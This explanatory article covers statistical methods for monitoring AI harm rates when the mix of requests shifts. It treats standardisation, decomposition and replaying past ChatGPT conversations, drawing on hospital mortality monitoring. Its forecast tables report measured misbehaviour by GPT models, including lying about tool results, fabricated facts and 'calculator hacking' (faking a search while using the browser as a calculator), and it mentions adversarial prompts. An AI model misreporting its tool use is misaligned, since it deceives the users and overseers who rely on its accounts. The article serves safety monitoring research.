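# Risk-adjusted monitoring of AI harm rates when the mix of requests changes

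## Why a harm rate can rise when the model has not changed

Risk-adjusted monitoring is a group of statistical methods for working out whether bad outcomes have become more common because the people or machines doing the work have got worse at it or because the work has got harder. Hospitals developed many of these methods because a heart surgeon who takes on older and sicker patients will see more of them die, even when operating as well as before. To judge the surgeon fairly, a hospital compares the number of deaths with the number expected among those particular patients.

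A small fraction of the replies from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are harmful. For example, they may help with a crime or encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. If that fraction rises by half in a month, the company may have released a worse model or weakened a filter. But it may also have changed nothing, while more people asked the kinds of question that most often get harmful replies. The extra harm is real either way, but the company needs to know the cause, because going back to last month's model only helps if the new model was at fault.

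### Counting harm

The unit to count is the *request*, which consists of one user message, the conversation before it, and the model's reply. A *harm event* is a reply that meets a written definition of harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT for OpenAI, each with a short definition. Their self-harm category covers unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, and their mental health category covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Widening such a definition would immediately raise a company's harm numbers, so the wording has to stay the same across the months being compared.

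The *crude harm rate* is the number of harm events divided by the number of requests, without any adjustment. Rates per 100,000 requests are easier to read than percentages because most harms are so rare. In ChatGPT traffic from March 2026, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm events per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies (0.0037%), 4.6 for extremism, 39.0 for hate and 110.2 for disallowed sexual content. Another language model did the labelling, and the sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

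At that rate, someone who reads 10,000 replies has about a 70% chance of finding no self-harm events. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a similar limit for a sample of 100,000 replies. One event in that sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but the true rate must be about 0.003% for there to be a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

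The company wants to use these counts to measure the system's *performance*, which is how often it produces a harm event when it receives a given kind of request. The system is the model together with its safeguards, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation) and any filters that check messages or replies. Sheahan and Carroll kept all the safety measures running when they took their measurements because users interact with the whole system, not the model alone. Performance can therefore get worse while the model stays the same, for example if an engineer edits the system prompt badly. The rest of this section covers the more surprising case, in which the safeguards have not changed either.

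### Shares times rates

Some requests are much more likely than others to lead to harm. A *stratum* is a group of requests that an analyst treats as having similar risk, such as all requests for medical advice in Spanish. The *traffic mix* is the share of all requests that each kind of user, language, task or attack accounts for; hospitals call the equivalent their case mix. The *baseline period* is the period whose harm rates the analyst uses to set expectations for later months.

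With those terms in place, the crude rate has a simple anatomy. Take any stratum. Its harm events divided by all requests equal its share of requests multiplied by its own harm rate, since the number of requests in the stratum cancels out. Adding up the strata gives

$$\text{crude rate} = \sum_{s} \text{share}_s \times \text{rate}_s$$

The crude harm rate is an average of the rates in each stratum, weighted by each stratum's share of requests. This holds exactly for any set of strata, provided that every request falls into exactly one of them, and it assumes nothing about how harm arises. The crude rate can therefore change because the rates within strata changed or because the mix of requests did.

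This example uses invented numbers to show how much a change in the mix of requests can raise the overall harm rate by itself. Suppose an assistant receives ordinary requests, requests for personal advice, and adversarial prompts, which are written to make the model produce what it is meant to refuse. In the baseline period, their harm rates are 2, 20 and 500 per 100,000. Some months later, those rates are the same, but the mix has changed.

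| Stratum (invented numbers) | Harm rate per 100,000 | Share, baseline | Share × rate, baseline | Share, later | Share × rate, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 2 | 95% | 1.90 | 90% | 1.80 |
| Personal advice | 20 | 4.8% | 0.96 | 9.5% | 1.90 |
| Adversarial prompts | 500 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 2.50 |
| All requests | | 100% | **3.86** | 100% | **6.20** |

The crude rate rises 61%, from 3.86 to 6.2 harm events per 100,000 requests, even though the rate does not rise in any stratum. At ten million requests a month, that is 620 harm events instead of 386. Nine requests in ten are still ordinary. Most of the increase (1.5 of the 2.34 events per 100,000) comes from adversarial prompts, whose share of requests grew by 0.3 percentage points. A traffic report that rounds to whole percentages could miss that change.

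A change in mix can also hide a real deterioration, which is more dangerous than a false alarm because a false alarm at least starts an investigation. Suppose traffic drifts from the harder mix back to 95%, 4.8% and 0.2%, while every stratum's rate rises by half, to 3, 30 and 750. The crude rate falls from 6.2 to 5.79. A manager who watches only that number sees harm fall by about 7% and has no reason to look further, although every kind of user now faces a 50% higher risk. With this change in mix, every stratum's rate could rise by up to 60% without pushing the crude rate above its starting level.

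The example treats each stratum as uniform, but real strata contain requests that differ in risk. If people asking for personal advice used to want help with a difficult colleague, and more of them are now in the middle of a crisis, the harm rate in that stratum will rise even though the system has not changed. The mix has shifted within the stratum, where the table cannot show it. Standardisation splits a change in the overall rate into a part due to mix and a part due to rates within strata, so its accuracy depends on how well the strata are defined.

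### How fast the mix of AI use moves

This matters mainly because the way people use AI systems changes over time. The companies' own usage data show changes on every timescale from hours to years.

The mix of requests changes over the week. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Conversations shift from business letters and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. If the share of personal advice in the invented example grew in the same proportion every weekend, to about 6.9% at the expense of ordinary requests, the crude rate would rise by about 10% each Saturday, from 3.86 to 4.24, and fall back each Monday. The mix also changes on particular dates. On 14 April, the day before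 the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

The mix of requests can shift more over a quarter. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer site and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to the Economic Index report on that period by Anthropic (2026). This was partly because students in some countries were on winter break and partly because many new, more casual users had joined. Such shifts can also reverse. In an earlier report by Anthropic (2026), the share of conversations in which users hand over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% by November. An analyst who had extended the summer's trend into the autumn would have overestimated that share.

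The mix of ChatGPT requests has changed even more over two years. OpenAI's data show that writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice now leads with 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Work-related requests dropped from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer use (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The closest match to the invented example is advice in American use of ChatGPT at work, which rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of requests in one year (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Advice at work may carry different risks from personal advice, but the increase shows that a kind of request can grow its share by more than half within a year.

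The users change along with the tasks. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese as the languages whose shares have grown fastest in relative terms since July 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) that daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold in one year. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

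These figures have gaps. The ChatGPT series samples messages from individual accounts and excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Some of the apparent change may be requests moving between products, as Anthropic saw when coding work migrated from its chat site to its interface for developers. Such a move still changes the mix for anyone monitoring a single product. The size of a shift also depends on the data release. Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) notes that the rise in information-seeking looks smaller in the October 2026 figures than in earlier ones. None of the numbers above counts adversarial prompts, the stratum that accounted for most of the harm in the example.

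Usage data also don't show that harm rates change with the mix of requests. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied while a single model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the variation under a single model was larger, though the largest jumps came with new models. OpenAI was also updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those weeks, so some of the week-to-week variation must reflect changes in performance, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

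The hate rate rose from 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.2 sample ran from 11 December to the end of January, across the holidays, and the GPT-5.4 sample covered two weeks in March. The two rates alone are not enough to tell how much of the rise is due to the model rather than the mix of requests.

### Why surgeons got there first

The charts that hospitals use to watch for rising death rates came from factories, which had little need to adjust them. In *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001) pointed out that machine inputs are usually much alike, while patients who undergo the same operation can differ enormously. Surgeons also do not control which patients other doctors refer to them. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) warned that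 an unadjusted chart may raise the alarm simply because a change in referral patterns has brought in more high-risk patients.

The problem was pressing because some hospitals, in well-publicised cases, had let high complication rates continue for too long before anyone noticed. In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998) also found the problem in the records of one London heart unit. The death rate predicted from patients' condition and planned operation moved between 8.7% and 10.6% from year to year, mostly because the patients' ages changed.

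The same arithmetic works for surgical patients and chatbot requests, because each arrives with some risk and ends in an outcome that someone can record as yes or no. However, a surgical team records the patient's age, blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function beforehand, whereas a company that runs a chatbot often has little more than the text to go on. Death within 30 days of an operation also needs little interpretation, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply met the definition of harm. Unlike a surgical patient, the author of an adversarial prompt wants the harmful outcome, and can reword the prompt and resend it until one occurs. Because one person can send thousands of requests, or thousands of people can copy one prompt, the mix of requests can also change sharply within a day, unlike the mix of patients on a surgical waiting list.

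The system also affects which requests arrive. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT messages involving multimedia rose to 7.8% after it released a new image generator in April 2026. Something similar can happen within a single conversation. Because a request includes everything said before it, a bad early reply, such as one that goes along with a user's delusion, can make the next message riskier. An analyst who counts that added risk as part of the traffic mix will understate the system's contribution to harm.

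## Stratification and standardisation

The crude harm rate depends on both the mix of requests and the harm rate for each type of request, so we hold one fixed to see the effect of the other. Statisticians have done this with death rates since the 1840s. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes how Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London in December 1843 that districts be compared by average age at death. Neison, an actuary, objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages. A district full of young families will have a low average age at death even if it is healthy. Neison then worked out both of the methods used today, apparently over Christmas. *Direct standardisation* applies each district's death rates to one fixed population, while *indirect standardisation* applies one fixed set of death rates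 to each district's own population.

To illustrate both methods on AI traffic, suppose the invented assistant from the last section now receives 10 million requests a week in the later, harder mix, and 700 harm events occur in one week. The expected number of harm events in each stratum is its number of requests multiplied by its baseline rate.

| Stratum (invented numbers) | Requests | Baseline rate per 100,000 | Expected harm events | Observed harm events | Observed ÷ expected |
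|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 9,000,000 | 2 | 180 | 180 | 1.00 |
| Personal advice | 950,000 | 20 | 190 | 190 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial prompts | 50,000 | 500 | 250 | 330 | 1.32 |
| All requests | 10,000,000 | | 620 | 700 | 1.13 |

The crude rate is now 7.00 per 100,000, or 1.81 times the baseline rate of 3.86. Someone who saw only that ratio would think the assistant had become almost twice as harmful.

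### Each stratum alone

The simplest remedy is to compare each stratum only with its own past. This works very well here because it shows engineers where to start looking. The harm rates for ordinary requests and personal advice have not changed, while the rate for adversarial prompts has risen from 500 to 660 per 100,000.

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners in three of seven sessions described tracking their metrics separately by categories such as geography or market segment, because changes often affect one group but not others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter, but accuracy could drop much more for some group of patients.

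The method needs the number of requests and the number of harm events in every stratum, for both periods. With 200 strata and a weekly test that wrongly flags an unchanged stratum 5% of the time, about ten strata will look worse each week by chance. Singh and colleagues address this by having an expert decide in advance the smallest group and the smallest deterioration that matter, then running a single test of whether any group exceeds both limits. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model will usually still want one overall number as well.

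### Direct standardisation

Let $w_s$ be the share of stratum $s$ in a fixed reference mix, and $r_s$ the harm rate in that stratum this week. Then

$$\text{directly standardised rate} = \sum_s w_s\, r_s$$

With the baseline mix as the reference, the standardised rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.048 × 20 + 0.002 × 660 = 4.18 per 100,000. Dividing by the baseline rate of 3.86 gives a ratio of 1.08, so today's system would cause harm 8% more often than the baseline system did on the same mix of requests. Because the reference mix never changes, an analyst can plot this rate weekly and compare any two points.

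Direct standardisation needs a reliable current rate for every stratum, including those that now receive few requests. Suppose a stratum made up 1% of baseline requests, but most of its users have since moved to another product and it now receives only 1,000 requests a week. A single harm event there gives a rate of 100 per 100,000. Multiplied by the stratum's 1% baseline share, that adds 1.0 per 100,000 to the standardised rate, which is 26% of the overall baseline rate.

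A stratum with no requests is worse, because it has no rate. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, show what happens if an analyst leaves it out. In their example, a hospital that admits no children has death rates 20% higher than its neighbour for both adults and the elderly. Children make up a quarter of the reference population, so the hospital's total loses a quarter of its weight, and its standardised death rate comes out 20% lower than its neighbour's. Scaling the remaining weights back up to 100% makes the rate 7% higher, which is the right direction but understates the difference. Empty strata are common in practice. When Nicholl and colleagues sorted six million admissions to 146 English hospitals into more than 5,000 kinds of patient, every hospital had some kinds missing.

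Strata with many requests but no harm events are a smaller problem. Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, ran simulations with 19 age groups and found that the total number of events mattered much more than how many groups had none. They advise against giving a directly standardised rate when there are fewer than ten events in total, and Australian and American health agencies set the minimum at 25. Ten is a lenient minimum, because with ten events the 95% interval (a range built to contain the true value 95% of the time) runs from about half the estimated rate to about twice it.

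### Indirect standardisation

Indirect standardisation avoids this week's stratum rates altogether. Let $n_s$ be the number of requests in stratum $s$ this week, $b_s$ its baseline rate and $O$ the total number of harm events observed. Then

$$E = \sum_s n_s\, b_s, \qquad \text{O/E ratio} = \frac{O}{E}$$

In the example this is 700/620, or 1.13. This week's users suffered 80 more harm events (13%) than they would have under baseline performance.

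The calculation needs each stratum's baseline rate and number of requests this week, but only the total number of harm events this week, not their breakdown by stratum. Keiding and Clayton describe how this made possible a 1905 study of England's falling birth rate. English records did not include mothers' ages, so the researchers used Swedish birth rates by age from 1891 to calculate how many births to expect among English women, then compared that with the actual total. A company could do the same if its topic labels and harm labels came from separate systems that privacy rules prevented it from joining.

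Analysts prefer the indirect method when strata hold few events, because a single event then affects the result much less than it would under the direct method. In the nearly empty stratum above, one harm event raised the directly standardised rate by 26% of the baseline. It raises the O/E ratio by 1/620, or 0.16%, the same as any other harm event. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* (Evans, Seaton and Manktelow, 2013) concludes that the direct method is unlikely to suit hospital units unless they have a large number of events. However, the O/E ratio compares each unit only with the baseline, so the ratios of two deployments with different mixes may not be comparable.

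The standard error of the O/E ratio is roughly $\sqrt{O}/E$, which is 0.043 here and gives a 95% interval of 1.05 to 1.21. This would be strong evidence of a deterioration if harm events were independent and the baseline rates were exact. Harm events are not independent if one person finds a prompt that works and sends it fifty times. The baseline rates are also estimates, and if the baseline period were a single week of 10 million requests, the adversarial rate of 500 would rest on only 100 harm events. Allowing for sampling error in all three strata widens the interval to about 0.99 to 1.29, which includes 1, so the increase could be due to chance. The indirect method therefore still needs good stratum rates, but only from the baseline period, which a company can make as long as it likes provided that performance was steady throughout. With ten weeks of baseline data, the interval shrinks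 to about 1.04 to 1.22.

### Why one ratio is 1.08 and the other 1.13

Both ratios are weighted averages of the last column of the table, which is 1.00 for two strata and 1.32 for the other. They differ only in how much weight they give to the stratum that got worse.

*Hospitalisation among immigrants in Italy* notes in a technical appendix that the weights for the direct ratio are the numbers of events in the reference population. Under the baseline mix, 10 million requests would produce 386 harm events, 100 of them (26%) from adversarial prompts, so a 32% rise in harm from those prompts adds about 8% to the total. For the O/E ratio, the weights are the expected events in this week's traffic. Adversarial prompts account for 250 of those 620 events (40%), so the same rise adds about 13%.

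The two ratios measure different things. The O/E ratio, 1.13, is the one to use for estimating how much extra harm a company's present users are suffering. For a chart of performance over a year, the direct ratio, 1.08, is the more natural choice because its weights stay fixed. The choice can affect the conclusion. With the baseline again taken as exact, the 95% interval for the direct ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.17, so it includes 1 (no change), while the interval for the O/E ratio does not. The direct ratio is only slightly less precise in this example. Its interval includes 1 mainly because it gives less weight to the one stratum where the harm rate changed.

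The two ratios agree if the mix has not changed, or if every stratum has worsened by the same proportion. If all three rates had risen by 32%, both ratios would be 1.32. A large gap between them therefore suggests that the strata have changed by different proportions, and that an average of them may not mean much. An average can also completely hide opposite changes in different strata. If harm events in personal advice had fallen from 190 to 110 in the same week, the total would have been 620 and the O/E ratio exactly 1.00, even though the harm rate for adversarial prompts would still have been a third higher than before. Analysts should include the stratum table alongside any standardised ratio they report.

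### Splitting the rise into mix and rates

The O/E ratio also shows how much of the crude ratio of 1.81 is due to mix. The new mix alone multiplies the crude rate by 1.61, as the last section showed, and 1.61 times the O/E ratio of 1.13 gives 1.81.

People often prefer a split that adds up, so that they can say how many of the extra harm events came from each cause. The usual method comes from the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. Writing $v_s$ for this week's share of stratum $s$ and $w_s$ for its baseline share,

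$$\text{change in crude rate} = \underbrace{\sum_s (v_s - w_s)\,\frac{r_s + b_s}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_s (r_s - b_s)\,\frac{v_s + w_s}{2}}_{\text{rates}}$$

Each change in share is multiplied by the average of the old and new rates, and each change in rate by the average of the old and new shares.

| Stratum (invented numbers) | Rise due to mix, per 100,000 | Rise due to rates, per 100,000 |
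|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | −0.10 | 0 |
| Personal advice | 0.94 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 1.74 | 0.56 |
| All requests | **2.58** | **0.56** |

So of the total rise of 3.14 per 100,000, the formula puts 2.58 (82%) down to mix and 0.56 (18%) down to rates.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that when both the mix and the rates change, the split between them depends on which change is applied first. If the mix changes first, at the old rates, it accounts for 2.34, and the rates then add 0.80. Singh and colleagues use this order. If the rates change first, at the old mix, they account for only 0.32, and the mix then adds 2.82. The difference of 0.48 is an interaction that arises because adversarial prompts became both more common and more successful, so it belongs to neither cause alone. Kitagawa's averages split it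 equally between the two causes. This is a fair convention, but not the only possible one, so it is more accurate to say that the mix explains between 75% and 90% of the rise in this example.

Percentages are confusing when the two parts of a change have opposite signs. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* reports that the incidence of dengue rose by 24.6 per 100,000 over that period. Higher rates within age groups raised it by 43.9, while changes in the population's age structure lowered it by 19.3. As percentages of the total change, those are 179% and −79%, so it is better to quote the amounts.

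The formula needs only shares and rates, not individual records. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that an organisation can therefore publish what others need for the calculation without breaching confidentiality, which matters a great deal when the records are private conversations. But the result doesn't identify causes, because "due to rates" means only that harm changed, for whatever reason, within the strata the analyst happened to choose.

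### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) grades conversations with Claude from none to severe for *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could leave people with false beliefs, or if they hand the AI moral judgements or personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. A shift from coding to personal matters would therefore raise the overall rate even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

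Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using conversations in which users had rated a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They took 563,612 from October 2024 to November 2025, about 42,857 for each full month. Claude models graded all of them with the same instructions, so a change in the definition cannot explain the trend. In validation tests, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's.

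Sharma and colleagues found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. To check whether a shift in topics explained the rise, they looked at the six topics with the highest rates. All six had grown as a share of the sample, while software development had shrunk. But the rates within those six topics had also risen, in much the same pattern as the overall rate. The researchers concluded that a shift in topics alone could not explain the trend.

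That conclusion seems right, and another of their results supports it. Across the months, the share of conversations about mental health and psychology was strongly correlated (0.92) with the rate of disempowerment potential in those conversations. For software development the correlation was −0.92, and since its share was falling, the rate in those conversations must have tended to rise too. The researchers did not calculate how much of the overall rise came from the changing mix of topics. Kitagawa's formula would give that figure from the monthly shares and rates, although the interaction term could be large because risky topics were becoming both more common and riskier.

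The increase does not show that Claude got worse. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability among users, such as acute distress, also rose substantially. Sharma and colleagues list three possible reasons for this rise but could not separate them. Users may have become more vulnerable, which the researchers think unlikely, or more comfortable telling Claude about it, or different people may have been leaving feedback. For example, as models improve, fewer people have a reason to click thumbs down over broken code, so emotional conversations make up more of the sample even if they are no more common in Claude's traffic. New models may also attract different users and change how people behave, which would make the explanations harder to separate.

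The feedback sample was certainly changing in some way, since the proportion of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so if satisfied users became more likely to leave ratings, that alone could have raised the measured rate.

Research on other assistants doesn't settle which explanation is right. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024 and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. Overall use changed about three times as much, because new users differed from earlier ones. That fits a change in who is talking to the assistant. But participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) brought a growing range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including more sensitive ones such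 as mental health, which fits people becoming more comfortable with it.

Disempowerment potential is also difficult to use for judging the system because the grades depend partly on what the user does. For example, a user regularly asking the AI to settle questions of right and wrong counts towards a moderate grade. A rise in disempowerment potential within a topic may therefore reflect a change in traffic mix that the topic labels are too coarse to show.

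### How finely to divide the traffic

The same thing could have happened in the invented example. Suppose that 90% of adversarial prompts in the baseline period were crude attempts with a harm rate of 300 per 100,000, and 10% were skilled attacks with a rate of 2,300, which gives the baseline rate of 500. If skilled attacks grow to 18% of the stratum, its rate rises to 660 even though the system hasn't changed. Splitting the stratum into crude and skilled attacks would raise the expected harm from 620 to 700 and lower the O/E ratio from 1.13 to 1.00. The apparent deterioration would appear if just 4,000 of the week's 10 million requests were skilled attacks instead of crude ones.

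Coarse strata can reverse a result. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a calculation from 1882 by the Danish economist Westergaard, who counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. National death rates by age gave an expected 301, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.13 and medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors mostly lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where people died younger. Using separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside raised the expected number to 392, and the ratio fell to 0.87.

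Westergaard advised dividing the data into finer groups until further division no longer changes the result. This is a sensible check, but it can only cover factors that someone has recorded. Topic is the easiest factor to record about a chatbot conversation, but it omits much else. Hicke and Tomlinson found that frequent Copilot users completed more of their tasks than occasional users within almost every type of task, though their measure of completion was rough and human annotators often disagreed about it. If harm also varies with the kind of user, stratifying by topic will not account for the effect of an influx of new users.

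Dividing the traffic further soon leaves too few events in each stratum. Twenty topics, fifty languages and ten kinds of user make 10,000 strata, so 700 harm events would average 0.07 per stratum. Most strata would have no events in a typical week, and many would have had none in the baseline period either, so their expected harm would be estimated as zero.

Small strata make Kitagawa's split unstable as well. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* applies it to a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, with babies grouped by birthweight. Between 2015 and 2025 mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000, and the change in the mix of birthweights appeared to have reduced the fall by 0.45. Because the smallest groups vary so much from year to year, the researchers repeated the calculation with three years pooled at each end, and the change in mix then appeared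 to have increased the fall by 0.91. When harms are rare, a company should likewise pool several weeks of data before drawing strong conclusions from a split.

The other solution is to group requests by risk instead of by topic. Nicholl and colleagues estimated each patient's risk of death from age, diagnosis and other details, then sorted patients into 20 risk bands instead of the 5,000 kinds of patient. Every hospital could then have patients in every band, and the directly standardised results closely matched the O/E ratios. Hospital rankings were almost the same with ten bands as with 25. The bands are only as good as the risk estimates used to define them, which usually come from a regression model that pools information across many small groups.

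## Replaying past conversations to hold the mix fixed

Stratification and standardisation compare two different sets of requests by sorting them into groups with similar risk. With an AI system, an analyst can skip the sorting and give both models the same requests. A company can take last month's conversations, delete the old model's replies, and have a new model write its own. Surgeons can't test a new technique this way, because they can't repeat last year's operations on the same patients.

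OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation* and has started using it alongside its other safety checks before a release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues collected the ChatGPT harm rates in the first section to test how well the method works.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. They keep each message and the conversation before it, and delete everything after it. The candidate model then writes a new reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. Next, a grader (another language model, with fixed instructions for each category) labels every reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast for that category. After the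 release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

This is direct standardisation to the old traffic mix, with every conversation as its own stratum. If $w_h$ is the share of old traffic that looks like conversation $h$, and $r_h$ is the probability that the new model's reply to it is harmful, then

$$\text{replayed rate} = \sum_h w_h\, r_h$$

which is the formula from the last section with conversations in place of strata. One reply reveals very little about any single $r_h$, but the average over a few hundred thousand replies is a good estimate of the sum. No stratum is ever empty, because the analyst can always generate the missing reply. The mix cannot shift unseen within a stratum either, as it did when skilled attacks replaced crude ones.

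OpenAI mainly uses replay results to forecast the crude harm rate after release, so any change in the mix of requests makes the forecast less accurate. But testing whether the new model performs worse than the old one requires a fixed mix, so a replay can still compare the two models fairly even if its forecast is wrong.

### How good the forecasts were

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including deceptive behaviour and harmful content. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. Afterwards, they made the replay more realistic and revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

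| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three launches, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a fixed set of difficult prompts, was right in 7. Across all categories, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

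The correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly, however, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Repeating the previous model's rates was also hard to beat on the researchers' main registered test. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. That score gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, so it depended mostly on a few categories. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These differences roughly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

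The simulation predicted the new rates better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because the old rates were bound to do badly in the categories that changed most, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. The result still shows that the simulation picks up some real changes, which is useful because a forecast of no change gives no warning.

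### The forecast that got the direction wrong

The one miss among the 13 was disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a fall, but the actual rate rose from 53.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 88.7.

In the published replays of GPT-5.1's conversations, GPT-5.1 had a rate of 56.2 and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 37.8, about a third lower. But GPT-5.2's rate was 100.3 when the researchers replayed its own, later conversations. If the replay environment was equally realistic each time, GPT-5.2 did better on the same requests, and the crude rate rose because the conversations had changed. Going back to GPT-5.1 might then have made things worse. However, GPT-5.2 may have caused some of the change in the conversations, because the later ones include its own earlier replies.

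Replays also help explain why hate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000, which the first section left open. On GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 14.3 with GPT-5.2 and 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The new model produced about 75% more hate on the same conversations, while the actual rate rose by about 120%. The remaining factor of 1.25 could come from different conversations, flaws in the replay or chance.

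### Separating flaws in the replay from changes in the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed or because the replay environment did not behave like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on conversations from its own deployment. Let $F$ be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ the replayed rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and $P$ the actual rate. Then

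$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{P}$$

$F$ and $S$ come from the same model in the same environment, so any gap between them is due to the conversations or to chance. $S$ and $P$ come from the same model and the same conversations, so a gap between them suggests a difference in environment. The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The conversations can account for a factor of at most 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through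 different software from the live product's, a problem they have since corrected.

OpenAI considers this good news because fixing software is easier than predicting users' behaviour. That seems reasonable, but the 2.5 figure comes from a single launch. The two rates for GPT-5.2's sexual content, 37.8 and 100.3, already differ by a factor of 2.7.

The choice of which old conversations to replay also matters. Williams and colleagues drew on a long period to cover seasonal changes. They later suspected that the most recent conversations would have been a better guide, because of the week-to-week variation described in the first section, though changes to system prompts may explain some of that variation.

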